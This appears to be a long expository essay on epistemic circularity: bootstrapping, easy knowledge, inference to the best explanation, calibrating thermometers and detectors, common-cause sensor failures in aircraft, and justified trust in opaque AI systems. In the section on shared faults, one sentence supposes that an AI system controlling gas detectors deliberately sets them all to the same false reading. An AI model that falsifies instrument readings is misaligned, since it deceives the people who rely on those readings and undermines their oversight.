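### Which explanatory arguments are circular?

Some explanatory arguments have the same problem as the track-record argument. Alston objects that the argument from success relies on perception, because we find out whether a prediction came true by looking. He makes the same objection to an argument from the agreement of independent investigators, since we learn whether other people agree with us by listening to them.

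The circle can be harder to spot. Some philosophers, following Ludwig Wittgenstein, have argued that people couldn't share a language if perception weren't reliable, and that without a shared language nobody could ask whether perception is reliable. Alston replies that we can't rule out by reasoning alone that people are born knowing a common language. We know that they have to learn it through their senses because we have observed them.

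The argument from orderly experience starts instead from what a person knows by introspection. A woman can know in this way that she is having the experience of a cat on a rug, even if there is no cat. If she argues only from the order in her present experience, none of her data come from perception. But her argument may still rely on perception in other ways. She might describe her data as views of real objects. She might say that the vat hypothesis is improbable because nobody knows how to keep a brain alive in a vat, which she learned from books or conversations. Or she might prefer simple explanations because scientists have done well with them, which she also learned through her senses.

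Her argument also relies on memory. She can reduce this reliance by arguing only from her present experience and her apparent memories, a move that Cabrera, in *Kevin McCain and Ted Poston's Best Explanations*, attributes to Susanna Rinard. But she still has to trust her memory for as long as the argument takes. This doesn't make her argument circular as a defense of perception, since memory is a different source, though it would make it circular as a defense of memory. If someone asks why she trusts her memory, she will probably mention occasions when she remembered leaving her keys on the hook, went to look, and found them there. She would then be using perception to defend the memory that her defense of perception relies on.

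Alston argues that defending our sources of belief always becomes circular sooner or later, because people have only a few sources. If they use one source to defend another, they will soon return to one they have already used. He concludes that nobody can have what he calls full reflective justification for a belief, which would require an argument for it, an argument for each premise of that argument, and so on until nothing was left undefended. He compares beliefs to things tied down with rope: we can tie down any one of them, but we can't also tie down the rope, and the rope that holds that rope. He doesn't think this supports skepticism, because a person can have justification for a belief without having produced an argument for it. But it does mean that an argument from experience could, at best, support perception for someone who already trusts introspection, reasoning and her memory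 of the last few minutes.

### The driver and the fuel gauge

In a 2000 paper, Vogel described a driver called Roxanne, whose fuel gauge is highly reliable, but who has no evidence that it is. When the gauge reads "full," she believes that the tank is full. She also notices the reading, so she believes that the gauge reads "full" and the tank is full. She does the same on other days with other readings. After many readings, she concludes that the gauge is reliable because it has been right every time, although she has never looked in the tank.

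Vogel calls this procedure *bootstrapping* and uses it against reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a sufficiently reliable process produced it. Roxanne's eyesight, her gauge and her use of induction are all reliable, so if reliabilism is true, she now knows that her gauge is reliable. Vogel thinks she obviously can't gain knowledge this way, and concludes that reliabilism must be false. Richard Fumerton had objected to reliabilism on similar grounds in 1995: "You cannot use perception to justify the reliability of perception!"

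If the gauge has jammed at "half full," Roxanne will believe every day that the tank is half full and will count every reading as correct. She is certain to get a perfect score whether the gauge works or not, so by Bayes's rule her checks don't change the odds that it works. The run of 20s from the thermometer in the steadily heated room didn't change the odds for the same reason.

She could learn much more from the same needle if she used its positions as her data, rather than her beliefs about the tank. If the gauge has jammed, it is hard to explain why the needle drops on long drives and goes up after each visit to the filling station. This would be an explanatory argument for the gauge's reliability, and it could have failed.

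The track-record argument for perception is somewhat better than Roxanne's, because a second look can contradict the first, as when an apparent goldfinch turns out to be a yellow leaf. If such conflicts are rare, we can rule out senses that err at random, but not a steady deception. The argument from orderly experience could also have failed, since the woman's experience might have been static. It has Roxanne's problem only against a hypothesis that guarantees the same order, such as Vogel's own computer with a file for every object. Against that hypothesis, the woman needs a difference in priors.

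Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that reliabilists aren't the only ones in difficulty. If someone can gain knowledge from a source without first knowing that it is reliable, she can collect such knowledge and use it to learn that the source is reliable, which seems too easy. Cohen calls this the problem of easy knowledge. It also arises for philosophers who hold that knowledge depends on good evidence but don't require a person to know that her evidence is a reliable sign of the truth.

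The obvious remedy is that a source can give a person knowledge only if she knows it is reliable. This isn't enough if she can come to know that the source is reliable and that its reports are true at the same time. Some philosophers hold that a person's beliefs all become knowledge at once when they fit together well enough. James Van Cleve points out that she could make her beliefs fit by going through the same steps as before, so her knowledge would be just as easy to come by.

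To block easy knowledge altogether, she would have to know that the source is reliable before she could learn anything from it. If she can find that out only by checking some of its reports against another source, she must already know that the other source is reliable too. She will run out of sources and have to go back to one she has already used. The ancient skeptics knew a version of this puzzle, which philosophers call the problem of the criterion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that there seems to be no completely satisfactory solution.

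A defender of the explanatory argument can deny that checking a source's reports is the only way to learn whether it is reliable. If orderly experience supports the reliability of perception, a person can have a reason to trust her eyes before she relies on them for any belief about the world. This is an advantage over the track-record argument. But the same demand for a prior reason to trust a source then applies to introspection and to the inference itself.

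### Does the rule of inference need its own defense?

Someone might defend inference to the best explanation by saying that scientists have used it with great success, and that the best explanation of their success is that the rule works. This is rule circularity, because the argument for the rule uses the rule. According to Cabrera, Ruth Weintraub objects that such arguments don't discriminate well enough between good and bad rules. Under the rule of counter-induction, for example, if all the As so far have been Bs, you conclude that the next A won't be a B. This rule has a terrible record. But someone who follows it can use it to defend itself, as the crystal-ball gazer can use his ball, by arguing that because the rule has failed so often, it will work next time.

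A defender could use a different rule, induction, to argue that inference to the best explanation has usually led to the truth. J. Adam Carter and Duncan Pritchard call this "wide" rule circularity if the two rules belong to the same general way of reasoning. They think a "narrow" circle, in which a rule supports itself, is always defective, while a wide one need not be. But they doubt the inductive argument will persuade anyone, because they think people already rely on explanatory considerations when they use induction. Weintraub adds that we often can't check whether an explanation was right, since people use explanatory inference to infer the existence of things nobody can observe, such as electrons. Some explanations can be checked, for example by asking a housemate whether he had a midnight snack. The external world as a whole is more like electrons, because nobody can check it independently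 of experience.

Beebe argues that a defense from experience can't answer the skeptic. He observes that nearly everyone who works on this kind of inference thinks its justification is empirical. If so, anyone who prefers the ordinary-world hypothesis for its simplicity relies on what people have learned through their senses about simple hypotheses, and the skeptic is questioning that. Beebe concludes that the explanatory reply needs an *a priori* justification for the inference, one that doesn't depend on experience. He adds that this requires an account of a priori probability, and that it is unclear whether anyone can provide one. Kevin McCain replies in *In Defense of the Explanationist Response to Skepticism* (2019) that Beebe hasn't adequately supported these claims.

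Hasan, in *In Defense of Rationalism about Abductive Inference*, accepts the demand and tries to meet it. Suppose a chip implanted in a man's brain makes him believe Q whenever he believes P, and P does support Q, but in a way far too complicated for him to understand. Hasan thinks the man's belief in Q is unjustified, and concludes that a person who infers one thing from another needs justification for thinking that the first supports the second. If that justification always came from a further inference, she would need infinitely many of them. So there must be some cases in which she simply grasps that one claim makes another probable, just as she can grasp that a figure with three angles has three sides. Alston would reject the first step of this argument, since he denies that a person needs any justified belief about how her premises support her conclusion.

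If Hasan is right, probability has to be something people can know about without experience, so it can't be how often beliefs of a certain kind are true in the actual world, which we could learn only by observation. BonJour has suggested that worlds in which such inferences regularly fail are rare among all *possible* worlds. Beebe objects that "rare" has no clear meaning here, because there are infinitely many worlds of each kind. The same problem arises with numbers. If we list the whole numbers in their usual order, half of them are even. If we list them as 1, 3, 5, 7, 2, 9, 11, 13, 15, 4 and so on, every number still appears, but only one in five is even. The proportion depends on the order, and possible worlds have no usual order.

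Hasan instead adopts a view, going back to the economist John Maynard Keynes, that probability is a relation between claims. This relation is like logical entailment but weaker, and it depends only on what the claims are. For example, Hasan thinks we can tell just by thinking about it that Huemer's randomly colored dots will almost certainly look like static.

Frank Ramsey objected in 1926 that he didn't perceive any such relations. He suspected that other people didn't either, because they could hardly ever agree about which relation held between two claims. Even Fumerton strongly suspects that Keynes's relations are an illusion, though he thinks philosophers like Hasan need them to escape skepticism. Hasan replies that people agree about simple cases such as the dots. They disagree about what kind of thing they are grasping, but philosophers also disagree about what seeing is, and nobody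 concludes that people can't see.

This reply is fairly convincing for the dots. But that example concerns what a known process would produce, which is a likelihood. To reject Vogel's computer hypothesis, the woman also needs to grasp that it has a lower prior probability than the ordinary-world hypothesis. Hasan thinks we can see that a more specific or more complex hypothesis is less probable, other things being equal. This helps her only if the computer hypothesis is more complex. Hasan also admits that his regress argument shows at most that *if* any inferences are justified, some are justified a priori.

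Other philosophers think that people can be entitled to use a basic rule without knowing anything about its merits. Paul Boghossian argues that this entitlement comes from having certain concepts. If someone accepts "If it's raining, the match is off" and "It's raining," but sees no reason to conclude that the match is off, he probably doesn't understand the word "if." Being disposed to reason this way is part of having the concept, so people may do so without an argument for the rule. With inference to the best explanation, it is harder to say which concept a person would lack if she understood everything about the crumbs and the open jam jar but never drew conclusions about who had been in the kitchen.

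David Enoch and Joshua Schechter argue that people may use a basic rule if it is indispensable to a project that reason requires of them, such as understanding the world. If people can succeed at this project at all, they can do so by using inference to the best explanation. This account fits explanatory inference much better than Boghossian's, which relies on concepts. But a critic could reply that it shows only that using the rule is sensible, not that the rule is likely to work. In the same way, it is sensible for a lost hiker to take the only path even if it probably doesn't lead home.

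### Trust without a prior argument

If people may use a rule of inference without first defending it, perhaps they may also trust their senses without first defending them, as reliabilists think. On their view, a woman whose senses are reliable is justified in her perceptual beliefs even if she has never thought about whether her senses are reliable. A brain in a vat with the same experiences is not justified, because its beliefs come from an unreliable process. The woman can't tell from her experiences which of the two she is, so reliabilism gives her no more assurance than Alston's track-record argument did.

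Sosa tries to give her more by distinguishing two levels of knowledge. She uses her animal knowledge to learn that her senses are reliable, and what she knows through them then becomes reflective knowledge. Cohen and Van Cleve object that her reasoning is the same as before, and that only the names for what she gains at each step change. Roxanne could also claim animal knowledge of her fuel level, conclude that her gauge is reliable, and end up with reflective knowledge of both.

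Carter's version of Sosa's view, on which the reliability of a person's senses best explains how she came to know so much, is less exposed to this objection. People who use perception to study perception have discovered illusions, color blindness, and drugs that cause hallucinations. They could also have discovered that eyes are much less reliable than anyone had thought, whereas Roxanne's method could never have revealed a fault in her gauge. But this doesn't help against a demon who also controls the research on perception.

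John Pollock and James Pryor defend a third view, on which experience itself gives a person a reason to trust it. In Pollock's version, if something looks red to a person, she has a default reason to believe that it is red, which other evidence can defeat. Pollock distinguishes two kinds of defeating evidence. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think that the belief is false, such as a label that reads "white". An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt that the experience supports the belief. If she learns that a red lamp is shining on the thing, its looking red no longer gives her much reason to believe that it is red, though she still has no particular reason to believe that it isn't.

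### A rabbit, an altarpiece and a man who keeps waking up

Vogel (1993), in *Dismissing Skeptical Possibilities*, tests this default trust with the case of Duke, who remembers taking a pill from one of two bottles, one of aspirin and one of LSD, but can't recall which. If he took the LSD, whatever he now sees is a hallucination, although his memory is unaffected. He seems to see a rabbit hop by. Default trust seems to let him conclude that there is a rabbit, that he isn't hallucinating, and that he must have taken the aspirin. But his evidence doesn't favor either pill. If he thought the two bottles equally likely, and he is about as likely to seem to see a rabbit on either pill, he should still think there is about a 50% chance that he took the LSD.

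Pollock could answer that Duke's memory of the two bottles is an undercutting defeater, so Duke can't rely on his experience of the rabbit. Vogel replies that default trust then applies only when everything seems normal, and in normal conditions people have other reasons to trust what they see. For example, someone who has rarely or never hallucinated can conclude by induction that she probably isn't hallucinating now. So default trust is needed only against hypotheses on which *all* of a person's experience is misleading, where induction from her past experience can't help.

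Vogel doesn't think it works there either. He imagines an art historian, Sam, looking at the Ghent Altarpiece. Scholars disagree about whether Jan van Eyck painted it alone or with his brother Hubert. Suppose the evidence slightly favors one painter. Vogel argues that if we need default trust to reject the hypothesis that Sam is a brain in a vat, that must be because this hypothesis explains Sam's experience as well as the one-painter hypothesis does. But then it explains his experience better than the two-painter hypothesis does. This has the implausible result that it would be more reasonable for Sam to think he is a brain in a vat than to think two brothers painted the altarpiece.

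This argument works against someone who uses default trust only to break ties between equally good explanations, but Pryor doesn't have to use it that way. He can say that Sam's experience immediately supports the belief that there is an altarpiece in front of him, and that Sam compares explanations only later, when he wonders who painted it. Someone who holds this view can also accept the explanatory argument as a second source of support.

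Vogel's other case is harder for default trust. Frank has an ordinary life until he seems to wake up as a strange creature in a laboratory, where equally strange experimenters are studying him. He gets used to this, but then he seems to wake up somewhere else, and later it happens again. Vogel isn't sure what Frank should believe, but he doubts that Frank should put much confidence in the latest world. Believing that *all* his experiences have been accurate would be worse still.

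To avoid that result, Pollock needs the breaks in Frank's experience to count as defeaters. Vogel can't see how they would. The breaks are logically compatible with accurate experience, since Frank might live in a very strange world. Frank has also never observed that breaks and misleading experiences go together, because he has no independent way of telling which experiences were misleading. He would need some further principle for the breaks to give him a reason for doubt.

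Inference to the best explanation can supply such a principle. To believe that his senses have always been accurate, Frank would have to suppose that his body and everything around it keep changing completely in an instant. It is a better explanation that some of his earlier experiences were dreams or simulations. The same reasoning should make him cautious about his present surroundings, since every earlier world seemed just as real until it ended. If the current one lasted much longer than the others, he would have some evidence that it was different. Without such a principle, default trust would let him accept each new world as real on his first morning there.

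## When agreement between instruments shows they are reliable

Roxanne could have checked her fuel gauge by pushing a stick into the tank, but the scientists who first tried to measure temperature had no such independent check. Anyone can feel that one bowl of water is hotter than another, but nobody can feel that the water is at exactly 50 °C, so they could only check a thermometer's reading against another thermometer. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang described how scientists came to trust thermometers anyway. *How scientists made temperature measurable* (Granados Mateo, 2026) retells this history and stresses that nobody ever found a final proof.

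### Choosing a thermometer without knowing the temperature

A mercury thermometer shows how far a column of mercury has expanded. To get a temperature from this, one needs a law of the form

$$X=f(Y)$$

where *X* is the temperature and *Y* is the length of the column. Testing the law would mean comparing the column's length with the temperature, which nobody can know to within a degree without a thermometer. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means "having to do with laws").

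Scientists could start by marking the thermometer's column at two fixed points, 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water, but even this took work. When the Royal Society set up a committee on thermometers in 1776, the boiling points marked on the best thermometers differed by several degrees Fahrenheit. Jean-André De Luc, a Genevan natural philosopher, spent four weeks shaking the air out of a flask of water, then heated it to 112.2 °C before it boiled, explosively. Scientists found that the steam above boiling water, at standard pressure, gave a steadier reading than the water did.

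Thermometers that agree at two fixed points can disagree at temperatures in between. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's book, gives readings from three thermometers that all show 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the one filled with water reads 26.

De Luc tested which thermometer liquid was most accurate by mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water. He assumed the mixture would be halfway between the two, at 40 degrees on his 80-degree scale. Alcohol read 33.7 and olive oil 37.8. Mercury came closest, at 38.6, and De Luc wrote that "certainly nature gave us this mineral for making thermometers."

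However, the mixture is halfway only if warming water by a degree takes the same amount of heat at every temperature. John Dalton argued that the mixture was hotter than De Luc had calculated, and René-Just Haüy's theory implied that it was cooler. Both relied on theories of heat as a material substance, which physicists later abandoned. To find out who was right, they would have needed a thermometer they already trusted.

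In the 1840s the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault set these theories aside. He asked only whether thermometers of the same kind agree with one another when people build them differently. If mercury thermometers measure temperature, it shouldn't matter what kind of glass holds the mercury. He found that it did:

| Air thermometer | Mercury in crystal glass | Mercury in ordinary glass |
|---|---|---|
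| 100 °C | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| 250 °C | 253.00 | 250.05 |
| 350 °C | 360.50 | 354.00 |

Air thermometers agreed much more closely. They measure temperature by the pressure of enclosed air, so Regnault filled one with air about 30% denser than the air in another. At about 340 °C their readings differed by only 0.3 °C.

These results don't support equally strong conclusions. The two mercury thermometers can't both be right at 350 °C, because a thing can't have two temperatures at once. Chang calls this assumption the principle of single value, and thinks neither logic nor experience can justify it. But it assumes much less than a theory of heat does, and anyone who thinks temperature is a real property will accept it.

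The agreement between the air thermometers shows that density makes little difference to the reading, but it can't reveal an error they all share. If air expanded a little faster at high temperatures, all of them would read too high by the same amount and still agree. Regnault also tried another gas, and at about 320 °C its reading differed from that of air by almost 3 °C. Chang points out that two kinds of thermometer could each pass Regnault's test and still disagree, in which case the test would give no reason to prefer either.

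Regnault's own method also seems circular. Some of the air in his thermometer sat in thin tubes outside the part he was heating, and he measured the temperature of that air with a mercury thermometer, the kind he had discredited. Chang thinks this was legitimate because the tubes held little air, mercury thermometers were fairly accurate at low temperatures, and what mattered was whether the final readings agreed.

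Chang calls this sort of progress epistemic iteration. Scientists start with an inherited standard, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first. Unlike a track record compiled with a single gauge, this procedure can fail at each stage, as it did for mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass.

### Agreement between instruments that work differently

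Comparing air thermometers with instruments that don't use air could reveal an error that all air thermometers share. Claude Pouillet made such a comparison when he measured the freezing point of mercury with an air thermometer, alcohol thermometers, and a thermocouple, which gets a temperature from the voltage where two metals meet, in this case bismuth and copper. The methods all gave about −40 °C. The expansion of alcohol has little to do with that voltage, so it would be odd if both were wrong by the same amount.

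Ian Hacking made the best-known argument of this kind in a 1981 essay, *Do We See Through a Microscope?* Electron microscopes showed small dark spots, or "dense bodies," in blood platelets. The spots might have been in the platelets, or the microscope might have produced them. Biologists used a tiny grid with labeled squares to find the same platelets under a fluorescence microscope, which uses the light that certain stains give off. They saw spots in the same arrangement. Hacking thought it would be a preposterous coincidence if two unrelated physical processes had produced the same false pattern.

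Suppose two microscopes each show five spots in an area with room for 100. If each microscope produced its spots at random, the chance that all five would match is about 1 in 75 million.

The grid gives a separate reason to trust the microscopes. Technicians draw it at a visible size and then shrink it photographically. They know which letter should be in each square, so a microscope that shows the letters in the right places has passed a test with a known answer.

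Van Fraassen replied that scientists help to create this agreement. They dismiss a feature as an artifact if it shows up in only one kind of microscope, and they adjust their instruments to bring out the features that persist. This is a good objection when somebody has tuned one instrument to match another, but it is much less convincing for a fresh sample, because nobody could have adjusted the microscopes in advance to show five spots in those places.

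Arguments like Hacking's are cases of common-cause inference, which the philosopher Hans Reichenbach studied. In one of his examples, two lamps in a room go out at the same moment, and it is more plausible that something cut off their power than that both bulbs happened to fail. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz (2012), in *Common Cause Abduction*, defines two events *A* and *B* as correlated if

$$P(A\;\&\;B)>P(A)\times P(B)$$

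In other words, they occur together more often than they would if they were unrelated. A common cause *C* explains the correlation if it disappears once we know whether *C* occurred:

$$P(A\;\&\;B\mid C)=P(A\mid C)\times P(B\mid C)$$

and likewise when *C* is absent. Once someone knows that the power is on, learning that one lamp has gone out tells her nothing about the other. Philosophers call this *screening off*.

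Dziurosz-Serafinowicz defends common-cause explanations on the grounds that they screen off the correlation, make it more likely, and are simpler than separate causes. He also argues that each of these reasons can fail. For example, if two unconnected sensors, one in Oslo and one in Lima, both give higher readings as they age, their readings will correlate.

Even a good common-cause inference doesn't identify the cause. If two microscopes show the same spots, the spots may be in the living platelet, or the chemicals used to prepare the sample may have produced them. The agreement supports both explanations equally, so we need another way to decide between them.

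### A model of unreliable instruments

Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, worked out how far agreement between instruments should raise someone's confidence when she doesn't know whether they work. In their model, a reliable instrument always gives a true report. An unreliable one is a randomizer, which gives a "yes" with the same probability whatever the facts are. The model also distinguishes a hypothesis from the observable consequence the instruments test for, though in simple cases these can be the same.

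Suppose the hypothesis is that gas is leaking in a building, and that its prior probability is 0.1. Each gas detector has a 0.5 chance of being reliable, and an unreliable one reads "yes" half the time. The probability of a "yes" is then

- 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 if there is a leak, and
- 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if there isn't.

If the detectors are independent, each new one that reports a leak triples the odds that there is one. The odds start at 1:9 and rise to 3:9, 9:9 and 27:9 after one, two and three such reports. "Independent" here means that once we know whether there is a leak, one detector's reading gives no further information about another's. The leak, as the common cause of the readings, then screens them off from one another.

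Taking another reading from the same detector is at first less informative than consulting a new one, because if the detector is unreliable, all its readings are uninformative. After *n* readings of "yes" from a single detector, the likelihood ratio is $2^n+1$, compared with $3^n$ for *n* independent detectors.

| "Yes" readings | Leak, separate detectors | Trust in each detector | Leak, one detector | Trust in that detector |
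|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 10 | above 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The first "yes" lowers trust, meaning the probability that the detector is reliable, from 0.50 to 0.17, because a leak was improbable and only an unreliable detector would read "yes" without one. Similarly, people trust a stranger less after he reports something unlikely. When a second and third detector agree, it becomes more probable that there is a leak and that each detector is reliable. Agreement can therefore support both a claim and the instruments that reported it, even if nobody has measured the gas another way.

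Three detectors have to agree, though, before trust returns to its original level. With one reading each, trust in a detector can't rise above 0.67 however many agree, because a broken detector would read "yes" half the time anyway. To learn more about a particular detector, someone has to test it repeatedly, preferably with and without gas.

Hartmann and Bovens (2001) also found that repeating a test with one instrument can be better than using several. Suppose each detector has only a 0.2 chance of being reliable, and an unreliable one reads "yes" only 20% of the time. Two "yes" readings from separate detectors raise the probability of a leak from 0.1 to 0.36, but two from the same detector raise it to 0.45. Unreliable detectors seldom read "yes", so a second "yes" from the same detector is good evidence that it is reliable. The probability of that rises from 0.11 after the first "yes"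 to 0.38 after the second.

That result depends on how the instruments fail. Claveau, in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, criticizes the model for treating unreliable instruments as randomizers and for comparing a single instrument only with fully independent ones. Many broken instruments don't behave randomly. If half of the broken detectors in the first example were stuck on "yes" and the other half on "no," the first "yes" from a detector would still raise the probability of a leak to 0.25. A hundred more "yes" readings from the same detector wouldn't change that probability, as with the thermometer in the steadily heated room.

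### When perfect agreement points to a fault

Detectors that seem separate may also share a power supply, a manufacturer or a software update, so one fault can make several of them err together. This is called a common-cause failure. The cause may be deliberate, as when a burglar, or an AI system that controls the detectors, sets them all to the same reading.

Suppose there is a 5% chance of a fault that makes every detector in the building read "yes," whether or not there is a leak. Otherwise the detectors work as in the first example. The probability that *n* detectors all read "yes" is now

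$$0.05+0.95\times0.75^n$$

if there is a leak, and

$$0.05+0.95\times0.25^n$$

if there isn't.

| Detectors, all reading "yes" | Probability of a leak | Probability of the shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.90 |

After three detectors agree, further agreement makes a leak *less* probable. Without the fault, ten detectors this poor would all read "yes" only about 6% of the time even if there were a leak, but with the fault they always would. If a hundred agreed, the probability of a leak would be almost back to its prior of 0.1.

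Now suppose nine detectors read "yes" and one reads "no." This rules out the fault, which would have made them all read "yes." The odds of a leak become 729 to 1, so the single "no" raises the probability of a leak from 0.19 to more than 0.99.

Better detectors would make unanimity less suspicious, but the shared fault would still limit how strongly it supports a leak. When there is no leak, the detectors all read "yes" at least 5% of the time, so their agreement can't multiply the odds of a leak by more than 1/0.05, or 20. With a prior of 0.1, the probability of a leak can't rise above 0.69, even if every detector is perfect apart from the shared fault. Making the fault less likely would raise this limit, but adding detectors would not.

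In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) found the same effect in several other cases. In one, archaeologists want to know whether a Roman pot dug up in Britain was made there. They repeat a laboratory test for a trace element in British clay because the test gives the wrong answer 30% of the time. But 1% of pots come from workshops that added the element, and those pots test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made. If every test is positive, confidence that the pot is British peaks after five tests, then falls back toward the initial 50%.

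Their other main case is an identity parade, in which witnesses try to pick out the culprit. In the experiments they cite, witnesses picked the culprit about 52% of the time, and they estimate that witnesses would pick an innocent suspect about 13% of the time. The police might also run the parade so badly that 90% of witnesses choose the suspect, guilty or not. If the chance of this is 1% and the suspect is initially as likely to be guilty as innocent, no number of unanimous witnesses can make guilt 95% probable. Even if only one parade in 10,000 is run this badly, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

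Gunn and colleagues use this to explain a rule in the Talmud. If all 23 judges of the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court, found a defendant guilty of a capital crime, the court had to acquit him. The rule makes more sense if unanimity suggests that something has biased all the judges, though it seems absurd if they are independent.

Confidence sometimes falls and then recovers. Gunn and colleagues point out that if the test on the pot still gave a little information after contamination, a long enough run of results would reveal where the pot was made. The decline lasts only if the shared fault means the results give no information.

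### Two frozen sensors

On November 27, 2008, an Airbus A320 took off from Perpignan in southern France as XL Airways Germany flight 888T. The airline had leased it from Air New Zealand, and the crew was checking its systems before returning it. The plane crashed into the Mediterranean, killing all seven people on board, according to *Information Sheet I* from the BEA, the French agency that investigates air accidents.

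The aircraft had three sensors for its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls and stops producing enough lift. Each sensor had a small vane that lined up with the airflow. The flight computers used the readings to keep the pilot from raising the nose too far.

Three days before the flight, workers rinsed dust off the fuselage without protecting the sensors. In *Hands across the sea*, BEA investigators David and Sartorius (2011) explain that water inside two of the sensors froze during the cruise and jammed the vanes. According to the BEA's final report, which James Albright quotes in a case study of the accident, the vanes stopped at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, which were normal angles for cruising. So the jammed sensors were right at first and agreed with each other. The monitoring system gave no warning.

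Later, at about 4,000 feet, the crew slowed the aircraft to show that the computers would prevent a stall. Airbus's manual called for this check at 14,000 feet. The protection never activated, because the two jammed sensors still showed a small angle. The third sensor, which was working, set off a stall warning, but by then the speed was down to 99 knots and the nose was 18.6 degrees above the horizon. The captain lost control while trying to recover. The ice was only one cause. The crew had improvised the check at a low altitude, and nobody corrected the horizontal stabilizer, which had moved to its full nose-up position.

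The shared fault would have been easier to find by checking whether the readings changed than by checking whether they matched. An aircraft that slows while holding its height has to increase its angle of attack, but both readings stayed constant, as a jammed thermometer's would in the fridge.

The aircraft also had an independent check. One computer estimated the aircraft's weight from its angle of attack, and another subtracted the fuel burned from the takeoff weight. When the two estimates diverged, a display showed the message "CHECK GW" (for "gross weight"). According to Albright's extracts from the report, the crew missed it. Water in a vane doesn't affect a record of fuel use, so this comparison could reveal a fault that comparing the vanes had not.

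In 2014, a similar fault sent an Airbus A321 into a descent even though its computers compared three sensors. BFU's *Interim Report* (2015), from the German air accident agency, describes how two of the sensors froze at nearly the same angle as the aircraft climbed out of Bilbao. The computers were designed to push the nose down if the measured angle exceeded a limit, and that limit fell as the aircraft flew faster. When it fell below the frozen readings, they did so, and at one point the aircraft was descending at 4,000 feet per minute.

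The computers were designed to reject any sensor whose reading was too far from the average of all three. Two sensors had frozen, so the computers rejected the third, which was still working. A majority vote protects against one bad sensor, but when two fail in the same way, it rejects the good one.

The pilots stopped the descent by pulling back hard on the controls. Technicians on the ground examined the three readings and suggested that the two matching ones might be frozen. The aircraft handled normally again once the crew switched off one of the units that processed those readings, and it landed safely. EASA's *AD 2015-0087* (2015), a directive from the European aviation regulator, cites an A321 incident of this kind and requires replacing angle-of-attack sensors.

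### A check from outside

The BEA's investigators could check the sensors without relying on their agreement. They found out how workers had rinsed the aircraft, and in a test they sprayed water at a sensor and examined the ice that formed in its housing. Engineers can likewise test a gas detector by exposing it to a known amount of gas. They need this kind of outside knowledge even to judge whether instruments are independent, because that depends on what the instruments are made of, who calibrated them and what has happened to them.

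People can check one sense against another in much the same way. A straight stick half underwater looks bent but feels straight. Sight depends on light and touch on pressure, so it would be a strange coincidence if a coin looked and felt round but wasn't. Hacking's argument therefore applies to the senses as well as to microscopes, at least for someone who already accepts that eyes and hands are separate instruments in a physical world.

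She can't check all of her senses at once from outside. If Vogel's computer produced her experiences, it would cause both what she sees and what she feels, and its file for the coin would make them match. It would also make the stick look bent and feel straight, so a mismatch between her senses wouldn't rule out the computer the way the one detector that gave a different result ruled out the fault in the building. How strongly the agreement between her senses supports the ordinary world depends on how likely a common source would be to make them agree. In the vat case, that depends on what a simulator's operators would want, which is disputed.

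Bringing in more instruments doesn't give her an outside check either, because, as Alston pointed out, somebody still has to look at them.

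## Reports about the world from an opaque AI system

People have to use their senses to check their senses, but a guard who doubts an AI system's report that the storeroom is empty can open the door. Suppose he has checked 1,000 of its reports this way, with somebody inside about half the time, and the system has been right every time. Roxanne's perfect score with her fuel gauge was worthless because she couldn't have got any other score, whereas the guard's checks could have exposed errors. If the system gave wrong answers in more than 0.3% of such cases, the chance of 1,000 right answers in a row would be less than 5%.

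This estimate applies only to cases like the ones he checked. He also wants to rely on the system when a burglar tries to fool it, so it would help to know why it has been right so far. Often nobody knows, because many AI systems are opaque, meaning that their users can't inspect or understand the internal workings well enough to see why a system gives a particular output.

### Computational reliabilism

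In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) argue that opacity needn't prevent justified trust in computer simulations, which run through far more steps than anyone could check. They adapt Goldman's reliabilism into a view they call computational reliabilism, on which a person is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation gives trustworthy results most of the time.

Durán and Formanek don't ask her to survey the program's steps, but if she claims that the simulation is reliable, they want her to have reasons, which Goldman's view doesn't require. They list four sources of such reasons:

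- Verification and validation. Verification checks that the program correctly solves the equations it is supposed to solve, and validation compares its results with measurements.
- Robustness analysis, which asks whether differently built models give the same result.
- The history of successful and unsuccessful uses of such programs.
- Expert knowledge, which they consider a weak source on its own because it can be idiosyncratic.

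These sources have to be reliable too. For example, a simulation of how neighborhoods become segregated may start by scattering households at random. If its random-number generator doesn't produce random numbers, nobody should trust the result. So each source needs support from another, and Durán and Formanek say they can't answer the question of where this chain of support ends. This is less of a problem for the guard than for the skeptic about perception, because the guard can stop once he has looked in the storeroom himself.

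*Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) extends the view to machine learning and contrasts it with transparency, which justifies an output by showing how the program computed it. For example, LIME fits a simple model to a complicated classifier's behavior near a single case. It might show that "sneeze" and "headache" counted toward a diagnosis of flu and "no fatigue" counted against it. Durán instead looks for "reliability indicators" outside the program. He groups them by whether they concern the program's technical performance, the scientific practices by which people build and use it, or the social processes by which a community comes to regard it as reliable.

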